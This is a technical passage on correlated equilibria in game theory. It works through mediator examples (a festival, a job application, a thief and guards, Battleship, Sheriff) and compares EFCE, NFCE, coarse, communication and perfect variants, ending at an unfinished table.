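In every Nash equilibrium, each person's payoff tends to 0 as the population grows. Anyone who stays at home gets 0, and so does anyone who randomises, because they must be indifferent between going and staying. Since f(1) is negative, not everyone can always go, so at least one person sometimes stays at home and would get at most 0 by going. The crowd that person would face differs by at most one person in n from the crowd faced by someone who always goes. Because f changes by at most 8 per unit of θ, someone who always goes gets at most 8/n, or 0.008 with 1,000 people.

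The average payoff, counting those who stay home, is θf(θ). It peaks at 0.552, when θ is about 0.597. But the 40% told to stay home would each get about 0.92 by going, so a mediator cannot recommend this attendance every time.

The mediator can instead recommend a crowd of share θ with probability p, choosing its members at random, and tell everyone to stay at home otherwise. A person who hears "go" knows that the festival is on and gets f(θ), which is positive. A person who hears "stay" could be in either of two situations. With probability 1 − p everyone is at home, and going would pay −1. With probability p(1 − θ) the festival is on and this person is not among those chosen, and going would pay f(θ). The incentive constraint is therefore

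p(1 − θ)f(θ) − (1 − p) ≤ 0.

Empty days give nobody anything, so the mediator should use only as many as the constraint requires. This makes it an equality, and p = 1/(1 + (1 − θ)f(θ)). Writing u for the share 1 − θ left at home, the average payoff simplifies to

pθf(θ) = 8u/(1 + 8u²) − 1.

This is highest when u² = 1/8, or u ≈ 0.354. The best crowd is then θ* = 1 − 1/√8 ≈ 0.646, and the festival takes place with probability p* = 1/(2θ*) ≈ 0.773. The average payoff is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A person who hears "stay" thinks there is a 45% chance that everyone is at home, which is just enough to deter them from going.

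No other plan does better in a large population. Since the total treats everyone alike, it is enough to consider lotteries over crowd sizes with randomly chosen members. For every θ, direct calculation gives

θf(θ) = (√2 − 1) + (√2 − 1)(1 − θ)f(θ) − 8√2 · θ(θ − θ*)².

We now average both sides over any lottery. The incentive constraint for people who hear "stay" makes the average of the second term on the right at most zero, and the last term can only lower the right side. The average payoff therefore cannot exceed √2 − 1, and it reaches that limit only if the crowd is always either 0 or θ*.

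The recommended crowd is larger than the ideal one because a larger crowd makes disobedience less tempting. The following comparison uses the smallest number of empty days that each crowd requires:

| | Ideal crowd | Crowd in the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Share who go when the festival is on | 59.7% | 64.6% |
| Average payoff when it is on | 0.552 | 0.536 |
| Probability that everyone stays at home | 27.2% | 22.7% |
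| Average payoff overall | 0.402 | 0.414 |

Near the ideal size, adding a few people hardly changes the average payoff when the festival is on, because the average peaks there. But it leaves fewer people at home, and each of them would gain less by going. Both effects loosen the incentive constraint, so the mediator needs fewer empty days. Rudov and colleagues prove that the best crowd is larger than the ideal one for every smooth f that is negative at both ends and crosses zero exactly twice. If f crosses zero more often, the best plan may alternate between two nonempty crowds.

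Mitsche and colleagues found the same kind of plan for the El Farol bar. Suppose going costs 2 when the bar is empty, falls steadily to 0 when half the population goes, and rises steadily to 1 when everyone goes, while staying at home costs 1. The ideal attendance is 50%, but on nights when the mediator sends people to the bar, their formula sets attendance at 63%. The average cost is 0.63, compared with 1 in the best Nash equilibrium and 0.5 in the ideal case. In the earlier example, the recommended attendance was no higher than the ideal of 99%, because the cost rose so steeply beyond that point that extra visitors would have done more harm than good.

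At the festival, the mediator recovers three quarters of the gap between the Nash payoff and the ideal one. This depends on the festival being unattractive when empty. Suppose instead that going pays 1 − 2θ, so that it is most attractive when nobody else goes. There is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone randomises, and with three or more people it is not a corner. But

θ(1 − 2θ) = (1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) − (1 − 2θ)²,

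and the incentive constraint for people who hear "stay" makes the average of the first term on the right at most zero. In a large population, no mediator can then raise the average payoff above 0, which is also the limit of the Nash payoffs, even though everyone is randomising.

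## Recommendations given move by move in sequential games

In a sequential game where players move more than once, a mediator can choose when to reveal each part of a player's plan. A player who knows the whole plan may see a profitable way to disobey that they would miss if they knew only the next move.

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) of a sequential game, a mediator tells each player their whole plan before play starts. In the extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) of von Stengel and Forges, the mediator still draws a complete joint plan in advance, but reveals each move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. A player who disobeys gets no further recommendations and can play any way they like from then on. The two concepts coincide if every player moves once and sees nothing beforehand.

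### A letter that works as a password

Von Stengel and Forges illustrate the difference with a signalling game, which Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, retell as a job application. A chance move makes the applicant strong or weak with equal probability. The applicant knows which, and sends the company either an eager letter or a generic one. The company sees only the letter and then accepts or rejects the applicant. Letters cost nothing, so the payoffs depend only on the applicant's type and the company's decision. The applicant's payoff comes first:

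| | Company accepts | Company rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong applicant** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Weak applicant** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

The total payoff is 14 when the company accepts a strong applicant and 6 otherwise, so if the company accepts strong applicants with probability a, welfare is 6 + 4a.

In every NFCE, and so in every Nash equilibrium, a is zero. The applicant's plan names one letter to send if strong and one to send if weak. Having heard both, the applicant has the same information about the company's likely reply whichever type they turn out to be. Both types want to be hired, so both will send whichever letter has the better chance. The company then accepts weak applicants with the same probability a, and its average payoff is

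½[10a + 6(1 − a)] + ½ · 6(1 − a) = 6 − a.

The company can guarantee itself 6 by rejecting everyone, so a must be 0. Welfare is then 6, and a mediator who reveals whole plans cannot raise it.

A mediator who waits can raise it to 10. The mediator secretly tosses a coin to make one of the two letters a password. The company's plan is to accept the password and reject the other letter. A strong applicant hears the password, while a weak applicant hears a letter chosen by a separate coin toss. Everyone is willing to obey:

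- A strong applicant is certain to get the job and cannot do better.
- A weak applicant has heard only one letter, which is the password half the time. Either letter gives an average payoff of 3.
- When the company hears "accept", the applicant is twice as likely to be strong as weak. Accepting pays 20/3 on average and rejecting pays 6.
- When the company hears "reject", the applicant must be weak. Rejecting pays 6 and accepting pays 0.

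The applicant gets 3.5 on average and the company 6.5. No outcome rule could have a higher expected total, because the company accepts every strong applicant. This total is 5/3 times that of the best Nash equilibrium.

The weak applicant's indifference disappears if weak applicants hear the password 60% of the time. By direct calculation, obeying then gives them an expected payoff of 3.6, while switching letters gives 2.4. The company still prefers to accept when told to, since accepting gives it 6.25 and rejecting gives 6. Welfare stays at 10, because hiring a weak applicant only moves 6 from the company to the applicant.

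### The incentive constraint

Each side in the job game moves only once, so all of the gain comes from hiding from the applicant the recommendation they would have received as the other type. In longer games, a player must also consider what happens after disobeying a recommendation.

Let Uᵢ(s) be player i's expected payoff when everyone follows the joint plan s. Let s[I, t] be the same joint plan, except that player i switches to a plan t at information set I and at every later one. A distribution μ is an EFCE if, for every player i, every information set I of that player, every action a available there and every alternative t,

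Σ μ(s) · (Uᵢ(s) − Uᵢ(s[I, t])) ≥ 0.

The sum runs over the joint plans in which player i's own earlier moves lead towards I and the recommendation at I is a. If moves by chance or the other players keep the game from reaching I, the switch makes no difference, so the bracket is zero.

The alternative t may respond to anything player i later observes, but it must be the same in every term of the sum. If player i obeys, their later moves can vary with the joint plan and so be coordinated with the other players' moves. After deviating, player i loses this coordination and can base later moves only on the recommendations already heard and on what they observe.

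### Two deterrents that one-shot games lack

Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Power of Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, describe how an EFCE can discourage disobedience in two ways that are unavailable in one-shot games. A player who deviates stops receiving useful advice, and an opponent who notices the deviation can punish it. Two small examples, calculated directly, separate these effects.

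Suppose two business partners will later try to meet at one of two stations. Each gets 4 if they meet and 0 if they miss each other. Before setting out, partner 1 can take money from the till. If so, partner 1 gains 1 and partner 2 loses 3, but partner 2 will not notice until later. In every Nash equilibrium partner 1 takes the money, because this cannot affect where partner 2 goes. The highest total payoff in a Nash equilibrium is therefore 8 + 1 − 3 = 6. An NFCE cannot improve on this, because partner 1 would know the recommended station before deciding whether to take the money, and so would take it and still go there.

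In an EFCE, the mediator picks a station at random and names it to partner 1 only after partner 1 has left the till alone. Obeying gives partner 1 a payoff of 4. Taking the money gives 1, plus an average of 2 from having to guess the station, for a total of 3. Partner 1 therefore obeys, and welfare is 8. Partner 2 would neither know about a theft nor punish it.

A deviation can be punished only if someone notices it. Players can threaten each other without a mediator, since a strategy in a game tree may include an instruction such as "if the other attacks, attack back". A mediator adds the ability to coordinate the punishment with other parts of the plan.

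Suppose a thief decides whether to rob two guards. If the thief doesn't, the game ends and everyone gets 0. In a robbery, the thief gains 3 and each guard loses 3. The thief then flees along one of two roads, and each guard, without seeing which, chooses a road to block. The guards catch the thief only if both block the thief's road. If caught, the thief loses 8 and each guard gains 1.

If the guards choose independently, at least one road always has a capture probability of at most 1/4. The thief's expected penalty on that road is at most 2, less than the gain of 3, so the thief robs them in every Nash equilibrium and the total payoff is at most −3. A mediator can instead tell both guards to block the same randomly chosen road after a robbery. The thief would then face a 1/2 chance of capture and an expected penalty of 4, so the thief stays away and the total payoff is 0. This threat would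 work even if all players received their full plans at the start, because the thief's plan need not reveal where the guards will go.

The mediator's draw from a public distribution fixes every instruction, including those for information sets that players reach only after someone disobeys. A "punishment" is the part of an opponent's plan that applies at those information sets. As Farina, Ling and colleagues point out, the mediator observes no actions and adjusts nothing during play, so it does not order a response to the robbery.

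The mediator also doesn't need to observe anything to withhold advice from a deviator. With perfect recall, a player reaches different information sets after disobeying a recommendation than after obeying it, so the mediator can leave out advice for the sets that follow disobedience. But the definition assumes that players cannot open instructions for an information set they have not reached. If partner 1 could take the money and still look up the station, withholding advice would no longer be a deterrent.

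### When players must commit

Coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players commit before hearing any advice, also has two versions for game trees. If the advice is a whole plan, it is the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE). Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, added the extensive-form version (EFCCE). Two questions distinguish the four concepts:

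| Concept | When does a player hear a recommendation? | When does the player decide whether to obey? |
|---|---|---|
| NFCE | The whole plan, before play | After hearing the plan |
| EFCE | Each move, on reaching its information set | After hearing that move |
| EFCCE | Each move, on reaching its information set | On arrival, before hearing that move |
| NFCCE | The whole plan, before play | Before hearing the plan |

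In an EFCCE, a player commits only to the recommendation for the current move, then decides whether to commit again at the next information set. A player who declines gets no further recommendations.

These concepts form a chain, in which every equilibrium of one kind is also an equilibrium of the next:

Nash ⊂ NFCE ⊂ EFCE ⊂ EFCCE ⊂ NFCCE.

Players have less information about their recommendations in an EFCE than in an NFCE. A player who knows their whole plan can copy any deviation available to one who hears it move by move, by obeying until information set I and then switching if the plan recommends a there. So if no such switch raises the expected payoff of a player who knows the whole plan, it can't do so for a player who knows less.

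An EFCE has a separate constraint for each move the mediator might recommend at I, whereas an EFCCE constrains only the average gain across those moves. A player who declines before hearing the move at I must use the same alternative whatever the mediator was about to recommend. If that alternative gains nothing after each possible recommendation, it gains nothing on average, so every EFCE is an EFCCE. Similarly, rejecting a whole plan before play amounts to declining at the first information set where the player moves. If declining gains nothing at any such set, it gains nothing at the outset, so every EFCCE is an NFCCE.

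Each set of equilibria in the chain contains the previous one, so the highest attainable welfare never falls from one set to the next. It rises from Nash to NFCE in Chicken, and from NFCE to EFCE in the job game. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm found that in one version of Sheriff, a bargaining game, the best welfare was 9.08 with EFCE, 9.57 with EFCCE and 13.64 with NFCCE.

In their version of the card game Goofspiel, players bid cards from their hands for a series of prizes, and a tie destroys the prize. All three concepts gave the same best welfare, which was 6 with three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3, and 21 with six prizes worth 1 to 6. These figures equal the combined value of all the prizes, so the best EFCE already avoids every tie and earlier commitment cannot raise welfare further.

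Agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE), which Forges introduced in 1993, does not fit in this chain. It treats each information set as controlled by a separate agent, even when several belong to the same player. A player can therefore consider deviating at only one information set while following the recommendations everywhere else. Every EFCE is an AFCE, because a player who cannot gain from any deviation from an information set onwards also cannot gain from changing a single move there.

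An AFCE can rest on a mistake that a single player could easily correct by changing both of their moves. Suppose player 1 can stop, which gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of (1, 10), or continue and then choose x, which gives (0, 0), or y, which gives (3, 0). An AFCE can recommend stopping and, if player 1 continues anyway, x. Continuing and then obeying "x" would lower player 1's payoff from 1 to 0, and changing x to y makes no difference if player 1 stops. The total payoff is 11. In every equilibrium in the main chain, player 1 continues and chooses y, for a total of 3.

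Conversely, some NFCCEs are not AFCEs. Cheval and colleagues correct an earlier claim to the contrary with a one-shot game in which each of two players chooses d, s or l. If anyone chooses d, both get 2. If both choose s or both choose l, both get 0. If one chooses s and the other l, the player who chose s gets 5 and the other gets 1. A coin toss that assigns s to one player and l to the other gives each an average of 3. Committing to a fixed action instead gives a player an average of at most 2.5, so the coin toss is an NFCCE with a total payoff of 6. But a player told to choose l would rather choose d. Since each player has one move, an AFCE here is a correlated equilibrium, and by direct calculation every correlated equilibrium of this game has a total payoff of 4.

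### When players report to the mediator

In the concepts above, information flows only from the mediator to the players. In 1986, Forges and Myerson extended the idea to communication equilibria, in which players of a multistage game also send reports to the mediator. As *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) explains, the mediator can then pass information from one player to another, but players can send false reports or none at all.

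Reports help when one player knows something that another needs. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. Player 1 sees where it is but can't talk to player 2, who must choose a box. Each player gets 1 if player 2 finds the prize. A mediator who receives no reports doesn't know where it is either, so welfare is 1 on average. If player 1 can report the location, the mediator can recommend the right box to player 2. Welfare is then 2, since player 1 has no reason to lie.

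In the job game, by contrast, a communication equilibrium does worse than an EFCE, so neither concept always gives the higher welfare. A weak applicant can claim to be strong, receive the recommendation meant for a strong applicant and send the same letter. Both types must then have the same chance of acceptance, and the earlier calculation again gives a welfare of 6. Partner 1 could likewise take the money, deny it and ask for the station. The EFCE in both games requires that players receive each recommendation only at the right information set, and a mediator who depends on their reports cannot guarantee this.

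A mediator could also send messages at fixed times without receiving any. *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* uses the name "extensive form correlated equilibrium" for this older idea. Such a mediator would not help in the job game, because the messages could not depend on the applicant's type and a weak applicant could again copy a strong one.

The number of possible message systems is unlimited, but communication equilibria can be studied using only direct ones, in which players honestly report all their private information, hear only recommended actions and obey. By the revelation principle, any outcome that some system can produce in a Nash equilibrium can also be produced by a direct one. *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* (2023) proves the same principle for a variant in which a player at a decision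 point may send the mediator any number of private messages.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

An EFCE requires a recommendation to be optimal only where it affects the player's expected payoff when everyone else obeys. It can therefore include a punishment that the punisher would refuse to carry out. Suppose each guard loses 1 for catching the thief instead of earning a reward. The plan that sends both guards to the same road is still an EFCE, because there is no robbery when the thief obeys, so the guards lose nothing by planning to follow their instructions. But after an actual robbery, each guard would rather block the other road to avoid the loss from a capture, and a thief who understands this has no reason to stay away.

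This objection does not apply to every gain from an EFCE. In the job game, the company receives each letter and each recommendation with positive probability, so the incentive constraints cover everything it might hear. At the stations, partner 1 obeys to avoid losing information, and nobody has to carry out a threat.

In *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, Marchesi and Gatti (2020) define a stricter concept, the extensive-form perfect correlated equilibrium, for games that do involve threats. They assume that players occasionally make mistakes at each information set, so every part of the tree could be reached. Apart from these mistakes, following the recommendations must be optimal in every game of a sequence in which the mistakes become increasingly rare. The reluctant guards fail this test, while the guards who earn a reward pass it.

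Marchesi and Gatti prove that every finite game tree with perfect recall has such an equilibrium and that each one is also an EFCE. The best welfare may therefore be lower than with EFCE, but it isn't always. In their example, player 1 chooses between an action that guarantees at least 1 and another that can never yield more than 1/2. After the better action, the mediator uses a lottery over three equally likely outcomes. An ordinary EFCE can leave play after the worse action unspecified. In the perfect version, the mediator must recommend that player 2 choose the move that yields 1 there instead of the one that yields 0, but the lottery stays the same.

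The mistakes must occur at individual moves. Dhillon and Mertens defined a perfect correlated equilibrium for one-shot games in 1996, but Marchesi and Gatti note that applying it to a sequential game written as a table of whole plans does not generally eliminate bad advice at unreached information sets.

Communication equilibria raise the same problem. A common remedy is sequential equilibrium, which requires every move to be optimal given the player's beliefs, even after a surprise, and those beliefs to be consistent with small mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) show which outcomes this allows in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*. They call an action codominated if no belief could justify it, given what the player knows and the assumption that others will avoid codominated actions in future. An outcome is possible in a sequential equilibrium with some message system exactly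 when it is possible in an honest and obedient Nash equilibrium that never uses codominated actions, even after a deviation.

This condition can allow punishments that rest on elaborate beliefs. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, player 1 should match an action that the mediator takes, but would gain by not matching it. Player 2 sees a mismatch and can punish it, but is willing to do so only if player 1 chose a particular self-defeating action, C, and then observed a particular signal. If player 1 had chosen C by mistake, player 1 would lie about it to escape punishment. With only honest reports and recommended actions, player 2 could never be more than half sure that punishment was justified, so player 2 would refuse to punish.

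Adding a "free pass" message, in which the mediator promises to ignore player 1's reports, solves the problem. The mediator sends this message by mistake with a tiny probability. Player 1 then has no reason to lie about choosing C, and the mediator can make a second mistake by breaking the promise and triggering the punishment. If this chain of mistakes is much more likely than ordinary disobedience, player 2 will believe that player 1 chose C and saw the signal when the mediator says "punish". This belief makes the punishment credible, although player 1 may have actually deviated in a different way.

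The argument requires a mediator who can make mistakes. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* rules out mistakes by the mediator, so a player who receives an unexpected message must conclude that another player has deviated. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) gives a reason for this restriction: if the messages represent signals that players really observe, there is no mediator whose error could explain an unexpected message. Whether a threat is credible can therefore depend on what the mediator represents.

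Punishments that benefit the punisher need no such beliefs. The guards with a reward want to catch the thief, and in the version of Battleship that researchers use to study EFCE, a player who sinks a ship earns its value. If a player breaks a truce, the mediator can tell the opponent to fire next at the place where it told that player to put their ship, and the opponent will want to do so. Persuading players to miss on purpose while the truce holds is harder.

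## Battleship: how a mediator reduces destruction

*Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019) uses a variant of Battleship to measure how much destruction a mediator can prevent. Each player secretly places ships on their own grid. The players then take turns firing at cells of the opponent's grid, starting with player 1, and learn whether each shot hit. A ship sinks once the opponent has hit every cell it covers. The game ends when one player has no ships left or both have used all their shots.

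When a ship sinks, the attacker gains the ship's value and the owner loses γ times that value, where γ, the loss multiplier, is at least 1. The game is zero-sum if γ is 1, but if γ is larger, every sinking lowers the total payoff, so the highest possible total is 0, reached when no ship sinks.

In the main example, each player has a row of three cells, one ship that covers one cell and is worth 1, and two shots. With γ = 2, the attacker gains 1 and the victim loses 2 when a ship sinks, so welfare is minus the probability that a ship sinks. The first hit ends the game, so only one ship can sink and a player who hits is safe. A player who misses can still lose their own ship to the next shot.

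### Random fire

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to place their ships at random and fire at random untried cells. Every untried cell is equally likely to contain the opponent's ship, and every hiding place is equally safe. Neither player gains by holding fire, because a hit earns 1 and removes the only threat to the attacker's own ship.

Player 1's first shot hits with probability 1/3. If it misses, player 2's first shot hits with probability 1/3. If both miss, each player has two cells left to try, and each later shot hits with probability 1/2. The probabilities are therefore:

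- Player 1 sinks player 2's ship: 1/3 + (2/3)(2/3)(1/2) = 5/9
- Player 2 sinks player 1's ship: (2/3)(1/3) + (2/3)(2/3)(1/2)(1/2) = 1/3
- Peace: (2/3)(2/3)(1/2)(1/2) = 1/9

Player 1 gets 5/9 − 2/3 = −1/9 on average and player 2 gets 1/3 − 10/9 = −7/9, so welfare is −8/9. Farina and colleagues report that no Nash equilibrium has higher welfare. Without a mediator, the players cannot reliably miss on purpose, because neither knows where the other's ship is.

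### The best plan, shot by shot

The mediator chooses a cell for each ship at random and tells each player only their own. Since it has chosen both positions, it can direct a player to fire at an empty cell. In the best EFCE, it does so most of the time:

| Shot | Hit chance with random fire | Hit chance with the mediator | Chance that the mediator's game reaches this shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first | 1/3 | 2/27 | 1 |
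| Player 2's first | 1/3 | 0 | 25/27 |
| Player 1's second | 1/2 | 2/5 | 25/27 |
| Player 2's second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/9 |

The probability of peace is (25/27) · 1 · (3/5) · (1/2) = 5/18, which is 2.5 times as high as with random fire. Player 1 sinks player 2's ship with probability 2/27 + (25/27)(2/5) = 4/9, and player 2 sinks player 1's with probability (5/9)(1/2) = 5/18. Welfare is −13/18.

Player 2 gets the whole gain. Player 1's average payoff is 4/9 − 2 · 5/18 = −1/9, the same as without a mediator, while player 2's rises from −7/9 to −11/18.

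### Why the players obey

It is easiest to check the incentives from the last shot backwards.

On the last shot, player 2 chooses between two cells and cannot be punished afterwards. The mediator can therefore recommend a cell only if it is at least as likely as the other to contain the ship. The cell it recommends contains the ship exactly half the time.

On the third shot, player 1 knows that the recommended cell contains the ship with probability 2/5 and the other untried cell with probability 3/5. Firing at the other cell is more likely to hit. But if it misses, the mediator's plan directs player 2's last shot at player 1's ship. The two choices have the same average payoff:

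- Obeying: 2/5 − (3/5)(1/2) · 2 = −1/5
- Disobeying: 3/5 − (2/5) · 2 = −1/5

On the second shot, player 2 knows that the recommended cell is empty and that each of the other two contains the ship with probability 1/2. If player 2 attacks and misses, the plan directs player 1's next shot at player 2's ship. Again, the average payoffs are equal:

- Obeying: −(2/5) · 2 + (3/5)(1/2) = −1/2
- Disobeying: 1/2 − (1/2) · 2 = −1/2

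On the first shot, each of the two cells that the mediator did not recommend has a 25/54 chance (about 46%) of containing player 2's ship. Farina and colleagues explain that here too, if player 1 disobeys and misses, the mediator can direct player 2's next shot at the cell where it told player 1 to put their ship.

Player 2 cannot always retaliate this way, because player 1 could then put the ship in a different cell and fire at random, for an average payoff of 1/18 instead of −1/9. By direct calculation, the plan works if player 2 fires at the recommended cell about 60% of the time after such a miss, with suitable instructions for the later shots. Player 1 then gains nothing by moving the ship, because the average payoff is −1/9 either way.

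Players carry out these punishments without knowing it. Player 2 sees only that player 1 fired at an empty cell, which also happens when player 1 obeys the mediator. If the mediator then recommends firing at player 1's ship, the shot looks to player 2 like another deliberate miss. The plan therefore does not depend on threats that a player would refuse to carry out.

### Why the mediator cannot do better

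Two constraints limit the probability of peace. Let a be the probability that player 1 sinks player 2's ship, b the probability that player 2 sinks player 1's, and q the probability of peace.

The first constraint comes from the last shot. It must hit at least half the time, and the game ends in peace only if it misses, so b ≥ q. The second comes from player 1's option to ignore the mediator. By placing the ship and firing at random, player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of at least 5/9 − γ/3, whatever player 2 does. Hence

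a − γb ≥ 5/9 − γ/3.

Since a = 1 − b − q and b ≥ q, this gives

q ≤ (3γ + 4)/(9(γ + 2)).

For γ = 2 the limit is 5/18, and the best plan reaches it. Direct calculation shows that plans of the same form reach the limit for every γ of at least 2. With a smaller γ, losing a ship reduces a player's payoff too little for the threat of retaliation to make player 2 always miss on the second shot.

### When losing a ship costs more

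The Nash equilibrium stays the same as γ grows, but the best EFCE becomes more peaceful. Using the formula for q:

| γ | Player 1 sinks a ship | Player 2 sinks a ship | Peace | Best Nash welfare | Best EFCE welfare | Difference | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.4% | 27.8% | 27.8% | −0.89 | −0.72 | 0.17 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 39.7% | 30.2% | 30.2% | −3.56 | −2.79 | 0.76 | 1.27 |
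| 10 | 37.0% | 31.5% | 31.5% | −8.00 | −6.17 | 1.83 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 33.8% | 33.1% | 33.1% | −88.00 | −66.22 | 21.78 | 1.33 |

As γ grows, all three probabilities approach 1/3, and the difference in welfare, 2(γ² − 1)/(9(γ + 2)), grows without limit. Much of that growth comes from the larger stakes. The mediator adds 1/6 to the probability of peace at γ = 2, and this rises only towards 2/9. The ratio of the Nash loss to the EFCE loss is 4(γ + 2)/(3γ + 7), which rises from 16/13 at γ = 2 towards 4/3.

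As γ grows, player 1's advantage from moving first disappears if it is measured by the chance of sinking a ship. Farina and colleagues state that the gap between the players' expected payoffs vanishes as well, but the formulas above give a gap that rises from 1/2 at γ = 2 towards 2/3, because the difference in those chances shrinks only about as fast as the stakes grow. This gap is still smaller than in the Nash equilibrium, where it is 2(γ + 1)/9 and grows without limit.

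In one-shot Chicken, by contrast, the mediator's advantage eventually shrinks as the crash gets worse, because independent drivers dare less often to avoid crashing. In Battleship, γ raises the victim's loss but not the attacker's gain or risk. Firing at random doesn't make a player more likely to lose their own ship, and a hit makes that ship safe. Independent players therefore fire just as often however large γ is.

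The mediator makes the attacker's own safety depend on obedience. An attacker who disobeys and misses is more likely to lose its own ship, and a higher γ makes that risk a stronger deterrent. The probability of peace still cannot exceed 1/3 on this board, because player 2 takes the last shot and cannot be punished for it.

### Larger boards

Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm calculated the best equilibria for boards of four and six cells, again with γ = 2 and one single-cell ship each. They report EFCE welfare between −1.27 and −2.1. These figures must be on a different scale, because welfare in such a game cannot fall below −1. Dividing them by four gives −0.525 for the 2×2 board, which matches the value that *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* reports for a game of that size.

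The argument about the limit on peace supports the same correction. With n cells and r shots each, player 2 has n − r + 1 untried cells left at the last shot, assuming that nobody fires at the same cell twice. The shot must hit with probability at least 1/(n − r + 1), so b ≥ q/(n − r). Combining this with player 1's guaranteed payoff gives the corrected figure in all four of their games. The table adds the three-cell game for comparison:

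| Board | Shots each | Peace with random fire | Peace in the best EFCE | Random-fire welfare | Best EFCE welfare | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×1 | 2 | 11.1% | 27.8% | −0.889 | −0.722 | 1.23 |
| 2×2 | 2 | 25.0% | 47.5% | −0.750 | −0.525 | 1.43 |
| 3×2 | 2 | 44.4% | 68.3% | −0.556 | −0.317 | 1.75 |
| 3×2 | 3 | 25.0% | 62.5% | −0.750 | −0.375 | 2.00 |
| 3×2 | 4 | 11.1% | 51.1% | −0.889 | −0.489 | 1.82 |

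The mediator helps more on the larger boards. With random fire, the first and last games in the table are equally destructive. But in the last game, player 2 chooses among three cells for the final shot instead of two, so the mediator can make that shot miss two thirds of the time instead of half.

The timing of commitment also matters. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm found that the mediator can achieve complete peace in all four games if players must commit to their whole plan before play starts, because Player 2 can no longer reconsider before the last shot. If players instead commit to one move at a time, the best welfare is the same as with EFCE. Player 2 can still reject the last recommendation, so the recommended shot must hit at least as often as a random one.

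A mediator raises welfare less if it joins after the game has started. In Ling and Fang's *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022), both players fired once at random before a mediator took over. With six cells, three shots each and γ = 2, the mediator raised welfare by 0.167 over random fire, less than half of the 0.375 that a mediator can add when present from the start.

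With three cells and two shots per player, the late mediator had no effect because each player had only one shot left. When each player has a single shot, the limit on the probability of peace equals the probability of peace under random fire, whatever the board size or γ. The mediator therefore needs at least two rounds of shots to reduce destruction.

All these results come from very small games, because the calculations quickly become too large. On a 3×2 board with four shots each and single-cell ships, a commercial solver took about 43 minutes. When each ship covered two cells, the solver ran out of memory, and Farina and colleagues' own method had not reached the required accuracy after six hours. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, noted that running times became very long on boards far smaller than the real game's.

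Ling and Fang developed a faster method that handles larger games by calculating recommendations only for the part of the game tree that play has reached. For those games, they report how closely the recommendations satisfy the incentive constraints, but not the resulting welfare.

The single-ship games also leave out a possible deterrent. If each player had several ships, a player who sank an opponent's ship could still lose one to retaliation, so the mediator could punish successful attacks as well as failed ones.

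## The Sheriff game: how extra rounds of bargaining raise total payoff

A mediator can also use moves that have no effect on payoffs. Farina and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the board game Sheriff of Nottingham. A smuggler secretly loads a cargo of up to N illegal items, then bargains with a sheriff for r rounds. In each round, the smuggler offers a whole-number bribe from 0 to b, and the sheriff answers yes or no. Only the last round of bargaining affects payoffs. If the sheriff says yes in that round, the sheriff takes the bribe and lets the cargo through, and otherwise inspects it.

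Each item is worth v to the smuggler if it gets through and costs a fine of p if the sheriff finds it. A sheriff who inspects an empty cargo pays the smuggler s. With n items and a last bribe of x, the payoffs are:

| Sheriff's decision | Smuggler | Sheriff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the bribe | vn − x | x | vn |
| Inspects and finds n items | −pn | pn | 0 |
| Inspects an empty cargo | s | −s | 0 |

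Bribes, fines and compensation only move money between the players, so welfare is v times the average number of items that get through. Welfare is never negative and is zero only when no items get through, so ratios between totals are informative here. Below, v = 5 and p = s = 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Bargaining without a mediator

Every Nash equilibrium of this game has a total payoff of 0.82. Farina and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from a result in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*. That paper computed communication equilibria, in which players can send reports to the mediator, for three versions of the game with a cargo limit of 10. In each version, every communication equilibrium gives the same payoffs, which total 0.82. This includes every Nash equilibrium, because Nash equilibria are also communication equilibria.

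This figure follows from direct calculation. When the cargo limit is above the largest possible bribe, the smuggler in a Nash equilibrium loads either nothing or the full N items, and never pays a bribe. If the chance of getting through makes a small cargo worth the risk, a larger one is worth even more. A smuggler with no cargo has no reason to pay, so a bribe would reveal a full cargo, and the sheriff would earn more from the fine than from the bribe.

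With N = 10, the smuggler loads 10 items with probability 1/11, and the sheriff lets the cargo through with probability 11/61. On average, the smuggler gets 50/61, or about 0.82, whether the cargo is full or empty, and the sheriff gets 0. For any N, the total payoff is 5N/(6N + 1), which is always below 5/6. The number of rounds makes no difference, because the early bribes are not binding and a smuggler with a full cargo can make the same offers as one with an empty cargo.

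If the cargo limit is no higher than the maximum bribe, the players don't need a mediator. With N = b = 2, for example, the smuggler can load two items and offer 2, while the sheriff accepts that offer and inspects after any lower one. Inspecting would also earn the sheriff 2, so accepting is a best response, and welfare is 10.

### One round: the bribe has to serve as a code

Suppose the cargo limit is 3 and the top bribe is still 2. The plan to load two items fails, because the smuggler could load three, offer the same bribe and get 13 instead of 8. Without a mediator, welfare is 15/19, or about 0.79.

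In an EFCE, the smuggler learns which bribe to offer only after loading the recommended cargo. With one round of bargaining, Farina and colleagues find that the best plan uses four cases:

| Items loaded | Bribe | Sheriff | Probability | Smuggler's payoff | Sheriff's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
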